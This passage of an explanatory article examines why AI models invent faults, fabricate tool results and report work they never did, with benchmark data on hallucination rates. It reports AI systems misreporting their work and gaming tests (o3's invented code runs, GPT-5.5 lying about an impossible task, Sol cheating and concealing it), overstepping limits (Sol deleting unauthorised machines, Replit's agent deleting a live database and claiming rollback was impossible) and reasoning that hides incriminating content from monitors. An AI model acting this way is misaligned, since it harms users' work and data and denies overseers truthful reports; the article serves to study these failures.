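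Song tested something similar by hiding the original requirements from reviewers of code and documents. This did not clearly make the reviews worse. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by two or three points for two Gemini models and hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance. The scoring also counted any finding that did not match a planted error as false, but a model had written the material, which may have contained other real errors.

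Missing context cannot explain the false alarms that Jin and Chen measured, because the programs were complete and the models could read the whole requirement.

### Two untested explanations

A third possible cause is that the reviews in training data mostly describe faults. People report bugs when software fails, and a code reviewer writes at length about the lines that need changing but may approve the rest briefly. A model trained on such text could learn that a review normally contains objections. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that because boundary mistakes are common in real code, a model may treat a familiar risk as proof of an actual mistake.

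This is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on reviews with different proportions of sound code, then comparing how often each copy raises false alarms. Training on blank images taught image models to decline, which suggests, though only by analogy, that training on sound code might teach reviewing models to report no faults when there are none.

The remaining explanation is that reporting no faults looks unhelpful. Raters who don't check the findings may prefer a review that lists five faults to one that approves the code, and training would then reward false alarms. The effect of Jin and Chen's longest prompt fits this idea. That prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the model answered "no", so a model that answered "yes" would have had almost nothing to write.

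But none of the experiments described here isolated this cause, and it cannot be the only one. Jin and Chen asked the models only for a yes or no, so neither answer looked more thorough than the other, and the models still rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs.

### Correct proofs rejected

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because each contains its whole argument and experts can usually agree on whether it works. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded.

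Naik and colleagues found that the prompt affected every model. A prompt that enforced strict step-by-step checking made the models reject more correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones) by 27.3%. They suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem, even when it has the whole proof.

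They also had a coding agent develop 12 prompts for finding errors. Together, these led one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to identify nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. However, with some of the prompts, the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The strictest prompt told the model to assume that a proof was wrong unless it was absolutely convinced otherwise, yet with this prompt the model correctly identified only 108 of the 140 errors.

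In this test, smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as larger ones did, with rates on average within about one percentage point of each other. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs.

The false alarms in advanced work resemble those in code. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, when used to check economic theory, objected to differences in convention and demanded unnecessary generality. These objections are much like the unstated requirements that Jin and Chen found. The paper describes missed errors as more dangerous than false alarms, because a claim that survives the check may still be wrong.

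*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of models that mark answers during training, concludes that they tend to accept too much rather than reject too much. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Overcorrection therefore depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

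### Bugs caught and bugs invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes this trade-off in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. People inserted bugs into code that a model had written, and OpenAI trained the critic on these examples. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented some. Longer critiques included more real problems and more imaginary ones, so the researchers added a setting to control the balance. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

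In the best results, a far larger share of the reported faults are now real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evidence on models that look for vulnerabilities in real software. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For another system, built on the openly available DeepSeek V4 Pro, 94.5% of reports on a production codebase proved true.

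Lbath and colleagues also found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The highest figures come from the strongest systems with published results, so they do not represent what an ordinary developer would get from a chatbot.

Model-based tools did worse in a less selective test. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sampled 6,442 warnings from model-based and traditional tools on real projects, used Codex to assess them, and found high rates of false reports from the model-based tools. The traditional tools often produced many more warnings, most of them also false. Codex can misjudge a warning, so the exact rates are less certain than those that maintainers or security firms have confirmed.

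The difference probably comes partly from better models and partly from running the code to test a finding before reporting it. If one function in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer that catches 90% of the faults can reach 90% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one sound function in a thousand. The models in Jin and Chen's experiment, which judged the code only by reading it, wrongly flagged sound functions far more often.

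A cautious system could achieve very high precision by reporting only the most obvious faults, so precision does not show how many real faults a system missed. Lbath and colleagues use precision partly because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities real software contains.

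## Why do AI agents report work they have not done?

Running a program can reveal that an AI system invented a fault. But if a developer has the system run the program, they may see only a message that the tests passed, and the system can invent that too. This problem mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that people give whole tasks to.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The tools are programs that search the web, edit files or run code. To use a tool, the model generates a request in a fixed format, which might contain the name of a test program and the folder to run it in. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model continues from this longer text, often with another request. When it generates an ordinary message instead, the loop ends and the user receives the message as a report.

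Nothing in this process makes the report match what the software actually ran. A model that has called no tools can still generate "I ran all 14 tests and they passed", because that sentence is text like any other. It can also generate realistic test output, like the invented debugger session someone sent to curl. Some products keep a log of tool calls, which a user could compare with the report. But people delegate work partly to avoid reading such logs, and many see only the report.

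### Where the information goes missing

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a function that calculates sales tax and to confirm that all the tests pass. If the agent has a tool for editing files but none for running code, it can make the fix but not confirm it. If it does have a tool for running code, the call may fail because the test program isn't installed. The call may also succeed but return only part of its output, since software often shortens long results before adding them to the model's text. The agent might then see only the first 200 of 900 test results, with no failures among those 200.

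The task may also be impossible. If one test requires the tax on a sale to be €20 and another requires €21 for the same sale, no legitimate fix can pass both. The agent can report the contradiction, which would probably help the user more than the fix.

The model often has better evidence of these gaps than it has when it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. A failed call usually leaves an error message in the text the model reads, and contradictory tests appear there too. A missing tool or a shortened result can be harder to notice, particularly if the software doesn't mark where it cut the output.

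An agent that lacks information can also act on a guess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, the largest of which is GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a user who authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Its report was honest in the end, but it had already acted on its guess as if the user had authorised it.

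### Code that o3 never ran

*Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), by the nonprofit research organisation Transluce, describes conversations in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. It gave a very long number and claimed to have tested it with a program, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake and claimed that it had found a real prime but had since lost it. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. o3 invented more detail with each new question from the user.

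Transluce found similar behaviour in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and less of it in the GPT models it used for comparison. Its researchers deliberately searched for such conversations, so their examples show that the model could behave this way but don't indicate how often ordinary users encountered it.

Users complained after o3's release. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi said the main reason to dislike the model was its many untrue statements, and quoted Peter Wildeford, who wrote that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Another user quoted there compared working with o3 to delegating, and said that spotting its hallucinations had become a new skill. These are impressions, without counts of how often o3 made things up. "Sneak" also implies an intention that Wildeford could not have observed in the drafts.

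Transluce suggested several possible causes. Some apply to language models generally, such as a tendency to hallucinate and to agree with what the user seems to assume. For example, a user who asks how the model tested a number assumes that it ran a test. Another possible cause is that o3 may have been trained with tools it lacks in some conversations. If it could run code during much of its training, "I ran this in Python" would often have been true and useful, and o3 could keep writing it when it can't run code.

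Two further causes are more specific to reasoning models. The first is training that rewards only correct final answers, which gives a model no incentive to report that it cannot solve a problem. The second is that the model loses access to its earlier reasoning.

### Asking an agent what it did

As Transluce pointed out, the software removed o3's written reasoning from the conversation before the next turn. The model then had access to the user's first question and its own reply, but not the reasoning behind that reply.

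Suppose the model produced a number by recalling a similar one and changing a few digits. The user then asks, "How did you check that it is prime?" The text the model can still see does not contain the answer, so it has to base its reply on the number and on how people usually answer such questions. People who present a large prime have usually run a program to test it. An honest reply would be that the model cannot see how it produced the number, but few people need to write that about their own work, so the model would have few examples to imitate.

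Apart from clues in the work itself, a model's only record of its earlier steps is what the software leaves in the text it can read. If that text leaves out a step, asking the model "what did you do?" is similar to asking it to summarise a missing file. The question looks easier because users expect the model to know its own history.

Lost reasoning explains false answers to follow-up questions much better than it explains false first reports. When o3 claimed in its first reply to have run a primality test, its reasoning for that turn was still available. Lost reasoning also does not explain the false claims of an agent that has just received an error message. The loss is also avoidable, because a developer can keep the reasoning or store a log of tool calls where the model can read it.

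### An impossible programming task

Impossible tasks are useful for measuring false reports because a researcher knows that any claim of success is untrue without checking the work. One common design takes an ordinary programming task and changes a test so that it contradicts the written instructions. An agent that passes the altered test must have ignored the instructions or exploited a weakness in the testing. A researcher can also check whether the agent reported in its final message that the task could not be done.

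Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave a version of the model an impossible programming task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model "lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples", compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

That is a large increase between neighbouring models, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not describe what made the task impossible, what the agent could see of the problem or how many samples Apollo collected. If the instructions required a finished program, their wording could explain part of the 29%, as with forms that have no escape value. The result also comes from only one task. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of "covert action", its term for strategically misrepresenting or hiding important information.

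In Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning also sometimes contained references to the possibility that it might be in an evaluation. It did so to at least a moderate degree in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. A model that treats a task as a test may behave differently in ordinary work, but the figures don't show in which direction.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 using recorded sessions of real coding work inside the company. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue the opening portions of these sessions with simulated tools, and used a third system to look for misbehaviour. GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity.

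### Results for later models

For GPT-5.6, the evidence depends on the kind of work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply for past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that it would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared many categories, however, and did not correct for the chance that some would change by luck. Simulated rates for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error.

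In coding work inside OpenAI, however, Sol committed more serious violations than GPT-5.5. Most involved going beyond what the user had authorised, but OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. Such cases were rare in absolute terms.

Some false reports are about future work. An agent may promise to keep working and return with the result, even though the software will do nothing until the user writes again. Sol made such promises much less often than GPT-5.5.

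OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol with its successor on two more direct tests. The first counts false statements about completed actions, access to tools, checks the model has run, and work supposedly continuing in the background. It uses coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit dishonest reports. With both models set to reason for as long as possible, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. The second test uses tasks that require a web search when the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

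The second test counts a model as failing if it answers from memory without mentioning the broken tool, even if it never implies that it searched. Such a model has fabricated nothing, though a user who asked for current prices would probably assume it had searched. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions in its products that discourage such behaviour, so the ratios compare the models themselves and do not predict what a ChatGPT user would see. They also can't be combined with Apollo's 29%, because the tasks are different.

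### What the grader can see

During reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to falsely claim success if doing so gets a higher reward than admitting failure. Which gets the higher reward depends on what the grader checks.

Suppose a grader reads the agent's final report and gives 1 point if the work appears complete. An agent that admits it could not finish earns *h* points, where *h* is somewhere between 0 and 1. The grader checks the work behind the report with probability *c*, and a false claim that it catches costs *L* points. On average, a false claim of success then earns:

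(1 − *c*) − *cL*

A false claim earns more on average than an honest report whenever the share of reports the grader checks, *c*, is less than (1 − *h*)/(1 + *L*). If an honest admission earns nothing (*h* = 0) and a caught falsehood loses nothing (*L* = 0), the false claim scores higher unless the grader checks every report. If an honest admission earns half a point and a caught falsehood loses one point, honesty scores higher once the grader checks more than a quarter of the reports.

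A grader that examines only what the user would see has the same weakness. An agent asked for a web page with live exchange rates could type in plausible rates, and a screenshot of the page would look finished. The grader would notice only by reading the code or changing the source of the rates.

Programming tasks can be graded more strictly. In Monorepo-Bench, one of the tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5, an agent edits files in a large collection of code, and hidden tests check whether the edits work. As with SWE-bench, the agent's report doesn't affect its score, so it gains nothing by claiming success or admitting failure. Training on this score alone would improve the code, but the honesty of the report would depend on other influences, such as the example answers used earlier in post-training.

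An impossible task in such a training set would do more harm. Every honest attempt would fail, so an agent could earn a reward only by getting around the tests, for example by editing them or writing code that recognises the test inputs. If the agent then described its method accurately, a grader that read the report would take the reward away.

METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Sol cheated unusually often in its tests. OpenAI thinks this may reflect training intended to make the model more persistent, which can lead it to keep pursuing a task outside the permitted limits. OpenAI saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasised persistence. An agent trained and told not to give up has little encouragement to report that it cannot finish a task.

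These explanations are plausible, but the results for o3, GPT-5.5 and Sol do not test them. Testing them properly would require training copies of one model with graders that check different amounts of the work, then comparing how often each copy falsely reports success.

### The deleted database at Replit

In a widely reported case from July 2025, an AI agent took destructive actions, made false reports and gave an account of its own behaviour. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with the agent of Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. He posted what happened on X, with screenshots.

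Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would separate its development databases from its live ones. The evidence for the deletion therefore doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

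Lemkin also reported that the agent had filled a database with about 4,000 invented people and given him false test results. These claims fit the pattern of an agent that makes a broken application look as though it works, but they rest mainly on his own account. Outsiders did not have the full record of tool calls that would show which tests ran.

The agent's explanations don't show why it deleted the data, just as o3's story about a laptop doesn't show that it had one. When Lemkin asked for a reason, the agent replied that it had panicked and called the deletion a grave error of judgement. Many news stories repeated the "panic". But the model generated that explanation afterwards, in answer to a question that invited a confession, and panic is a familiar human reason for breaking a rule.

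The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried, and the rollback worked. The agent had reported an obstacle that did not exist, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it.

This is one customer's experience with one product, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents delete databases. It does show that users should check an agent's account of a failure as carefully as its claims of success.

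### Invention or concealment?

A model can write a false report because it has no record of what happened, or it can leave out something it clearly registered. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what was in the model's context when it wrote the report, and preferably what its reasoning contained.

The UK's AI Security Institute found fairly clear cases of the second kind. In tests that OpenAI described, the institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol's reasoning described some of its strategies as cheating, but its summaries for the user often played them down or left them out. Missing information cannot explain this, because the model had written that information in its reasoning shortly before.

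In another example at OpenAI, a monitoring system reported that Sol had changed a draft research paper to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it "knew it had not". When someone challenged the claim, Sol examined the program and found that it assigned the expected answer without calculating it. So Sol may have recognized at first that the check was missing, but not that the program did not calculate the answer. "Knew" is the monitoring system's interpretation of Sol's reasoning, not a measurement of a belief.

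Tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks produced less certain cases. OpenAI had a second model read only the reasoning and predict whether the final report would be misleading. This was often easy with GPT-5.5, whose reasoning included a plan to answer as though it had applied the changes. Sol's reasoning was less explicit. It noted that the tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or included plans to tell the user. The final message might then present unverified work as complete.

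When a model plans to be open but then writes a misleading report, its behavior is hard to classify. It may have lost track of the plan, or followed the usual form of a final report instead. It may also have concealed the failure for a reason that never appeared in its reasoning. OpenAI based this description on cases the second model missed, so it probably exaggerates how often Sol's reasoning looked innocent.

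There is less evidence about o3's prime number, because OpenAI does not show users the model's full reasoning. The missing record could fully explain the later stories about lost numbers and laptops. The first claim, that it had run a test, could be a habit from training or a statement it knew was false, and the conversation would read the same either way. Apollo's 29% is uncertain for a similar reason. Apollo describes the result as lying, which implies that GPT-5.5 had recognised its failure, but OpenAI's summary does not include the reasoning that would show this.

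Reading the reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there when instructed to. Astra made fewer false reports in the tests, but when it does make one, the lack of an admission in its reasoning is weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it would be for Sol.

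## How often do current models do this?

The rate at which current models invent answers depends on a test's questions and on what its designers divide the number of wrong answers by. On one widely used test, the same GPT-5.5 replies give a hallucination rate of either 37% or 86%, depending on the divisor.

### Two ways to count wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, answer in part or decline. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses no points by declining.

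In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 6%. But the leaderboard defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined) = 37 / (37 + 6) = 86%

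The 86% is how often GPT-5.5 gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. If it could correctly answer 95% of a set of easier questions, the same rate would produce wrong answers to only about 4% of the set (86% of the remaining 5%).

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model is useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. This tiny model declined or only partly answered nearly every question it couldn't get right.

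Neither figure is exactly a rate of fabrication, because both include ordinary errors, such as mixing up two dates that the model had learned.

### Scores for the newest models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions most models had come to answer easily. On 1 November, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

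Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Fable therefore gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

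Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September ranking, which used the older questions, with a net score of 44. The three most accurate models that month were all versions of Claude, and the third answered 65% correctly, so Astra got at most about 65% right and at most about 21% wrong. GPT-5.5 got 37% wrong on the same version of the test.

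Anthropic also runs AA-Omniscience on its own models, without web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that Claude Mythos 5 answered 20.9% of the questions wrongly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 21.2% wrongly. But Mythos 5 declined only 5.7%, while Opus 4.8 declined about 21%. Their hallucination rates, as Artificial Analysis defines them, would be 79% and 51%.

Someone whose questions resembled the test would get about the same number of wrong answers from both models, but more right answers from Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 would probably be better for someone who asked mostly about things neither model knew.

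These results are not interchangeable with the independent ones. Anthropic reports a net score of 35 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Artificial Analysis reports 26. That 9-point gap is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The two evaluations may have used different settings, instructions or questions.

### Missing tools and missing attachments

AA-Omniscience covers facts that a model may never have learned. Anthropic has separate tests for missing tools and missing inputs, each with 500 prompts.

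In the unavailable-tool test, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. The model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it used a tool. In the missing-reference test, the prompt mentions something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the text meant to fill a blank in a template. The honest reply is to ask for the missing item.

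hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, lists the results from Anthropic's charts for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. It invented nothing in 84.8% of the replies about unavailable tools and 93.8% of those about missing references. For Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, the figure for unavailable tools was only 26.0%. Anthropic's later figures for Opus 4.7 were 89.5% and 91.8%.

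The rise from 26.0% to 84.8% exaggerates the improvement. Anthropic explains that it picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so the 26.0% doesn't show how often that model invented tool output in ordinary use. The older Opus 4.5, which scored 35.1%, may have shared some of the same weaknesses. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same period, scored 61.8%.

Comparisons between the later models are fairer, because Anthropic did not use their failures to choose the prompts. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better on unavailable tools than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. On missing references, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but the differences were within the margin of error. With 500 prompts, that margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way for a score near 90%.

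Mythos Preview still invented tool output for 76 of the 500 prompts. Anthropic noticed, however, that it typically replied that it did not have the tool and offered a command the user could run. Earlier models often generated a fake tool request followed by a fake result.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so these scores do not describe its newest models. They also cannot be compared with GPT-6 Astra's results. OpenAI ran a similar test with a broken search tool, but reported only that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra, which could mean the failure rate fell from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

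### The results together

The table converts all the scores to failures, so lower is better. "Independent" means that Artificial Analysis ran the test, and "developer" means that Anthropic tested its own models. The last column applies only to AA-Omniscience.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Tester | Model | Wrong or invented, out of all prompts | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
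| April | AA-Omniscience | Independent | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 86% |
| September | AA-Omniscience | Independent | GPT-6 Astra | At most 21% | At most 60% |
| November | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Independent | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5% | 11% |
| November | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Independent | Gemini 4 Argon | 2–4% | 4% |
| November | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Independent | Claude Opus 5.5 | At most 18% | At most 53% |
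| November | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Independent | Claude Fable 5.1 | 22% | 69% |
| June | AA-Omniscience | Developer | Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9% | 79% |
| June | AA-Omniscience | Developer | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% | 51% |
| June | AA-Omniscience | Developer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 50% |
| Spring | Unavailable tool | Developer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0% (on prompts chosen because it failed) | – |
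| Spring | Unavailable tool | Developer | Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | – |
| Spring | Unavailable tool | Developer | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% | – |
| By June | Unavailable tool | Developer | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lower than Opus 4.7 | – |
| Spring | Missing reference | Developer | Claude Mythos Preview | 6.2% | – |
| Spring | Missing reference | Developer | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | – |
| By June | Missing reference | Developer | Claude Opus 4.8 | Slightly higher than Opus 4.7 | – |

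Several of the AA-Omniscience percentages are calculated from rounded accuracy and net scores, so they could be off by a few points.

### Are models improving?

Models give far fewer wrong answers to AA-Omniscience than they did a year ago. When the test came out in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The best score is now 54, even though a newer version of the test lowered most models' scores.

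Some of this progress came from greater knowledge rather than less guessing. When the test came out, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and no model got more than 39% of the questions right, so GPT-5 must have answered at least 49% of all the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 reduced that to 37% because it had fewer gaps in its knowledge. When it lacked an answer, it guessed at least as readily as GPT-5, with a hallucination rate of 86%.

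Google's models changed in a different way, with wrong answers falling much more than accuracy rose. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 and was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, which implies that about 53% of its answers were right and 40% were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 55% accurate in Artificial Analysis' March 2026 results, and its net score of 33 the next month implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

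Accuracy rose by only about 6 points over these three models, while wrong answers fell by about 35. Most of those wrong answers seem to have become abstentions. We can't tell from the scores what Google changed, but they show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without making its model less accurate.

A year ago, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. But Anthropic's most knowledgeable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, now decline few of the questions they can't answer, so a developer's new model won't necessarily abstain more than its last one.

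At least one prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, now gives some credit for abstaining. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. If the index uses the models' percentage scores directly, Carbon would earn about 10.3 points from the two measures and Fable 5.1 would earn about 8.4. Fable is more accurate, so it would score higher under the right-or-wrong marking that OpenAI criticises.

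### Why a good score on one test may not carry over

The same model can be more cautious on one set of questions than on another. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions in English, Mythos Preview was unsure about 12.9% and answered 27.0% wrongly, according to the percentages hugobowne lists. On ECLeKTic, a Google test in 12 languages, it was unsure about 55.2% and answered 12.1% wrongly.

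Google took each ECLeKTic question from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of the 12 languages, then translated the question into the others. These questions may contain more unfamiliar names, which prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline in Anthropic's earlier experiments. Nobody has tested this explanation for Mythos Preview.

On SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. But when Anthropic compared six Claude models on this and three other tests of factual knowledge, Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on all four, mainly because it abstained more often. Mythos Preview still had the highest net scores because it knew more.

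A model that makes more factual errors can still lie less often under pressure. Sonnet 5 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience. On the public questions from *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Sonnet 5 lied in 3.1% of cases and Mythos 5 in 8.6%.

The form of the request also matters, as *PhantomFill* and *Mirage* showed. Anthropic found a comparable case while reviewing Sonnet 5's training. A user asked for the total cost of three water heaters that met certain specifications, and told the model to reply only with the dollar figure. The model had no tools for looking up prices. In its reasoning, it described an earlier estimate as "pure speculation without actual data access", but it replied only "$8,400.00".

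A review of Sonnet 5's training found that such inventions became more common as training went on, especially when a task did not include enough information to solve it. Yet the finished model did better than Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, which includes a score for hallucinating the contents of files and other inputs. Both findings can be true because the audit compares finished models across many simulated situations, while the review tracked one model during training. The audit score alone would therefore not show the increase.

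### AI judges and public questions

Developers often use a language model to judge replies, because people can't read thousands of transcripts for every new model. These judges make mistakes, as the one in *AbstentionBench* did, which matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of honest replies as inventions, the error barely changes the score of a model that invents half its answers, but it makes a model that never invents anything appear to do so 3% of the time. A developer then can't tell whether a drop from 4% to 3% is a real improvement.

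A judge may also favour its own developer's models. Anthropic tests for this by having Claude models score the same transcripts, sometimes telling the models that Claude wrote the transcripts and sometimes that another company's model did. It found measurable favouritism in Haiku 4.5, but less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by up to 0.4 points, and Anthropic detected no bias in Opus 4.8.

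That is reassuring, but the test changes only the name attached to a transcript. It doesn't show whether a judge prefers reasoning that resembles its own or overlooks the kinds of mistakes it would make.

Changes to the testing system can also make scores incomparable. In the audit for Sonnet 5, one model plays the user and sets up each situation, and another scores the result. Anthropic had switched to a more capable model to play the user, so it warns against comparing these scores with its earlier scores for Mythos 5.

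The main risk with public test questions is that they and their answers end up in a model's training data. The model could then score higher without becoming more likely to admit ignorance about other subjects. Anthropic used the public questions from *The MASK Benchmark*, not the private set, so its results could be inflated in this way.

Artificial Analysis checked for memorisation by comparing 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions in its new version. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is perfect, and models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, although an average over 86 models could hide an advantage for one or two.

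The answer key can contain errors even when the questions are private. An AI agent wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources, and an error in one of them could cause a correct reply to be counted as a hallucination. If the key were wrong for 2% of the questions, GPT-5.5's 37% would hardly change, but the errors could account for a large part of Gemini 4 Carbon's 5%.

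## What reduces it, and at what cost?

If training gives a point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. The most direct remedy is to change the reward, either by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately or by giving it a higher score for declining to answer than for a wrong answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

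Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give each answer along with a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence. The reward was:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 0.6, the model scores 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. With a stated confidence of 0.95, the average falls to about 0.24. For any chance *p* of being right, the average is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, and that highest average is *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model also scores higher on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

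A model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0, but those answers would score 0. Whether this deters the model depends on the scoring rule. If developers replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic one, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would score −0.07 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37, as we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with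 ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, so the model was still overconfident on unfamiliar material.

The model's average reply also grew from 92 tokens to 249, because the model analysed its uncertainty before stating a number. Without the analysis, replies averaged 113 tokens and the gap was 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped, leaving a gap of 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

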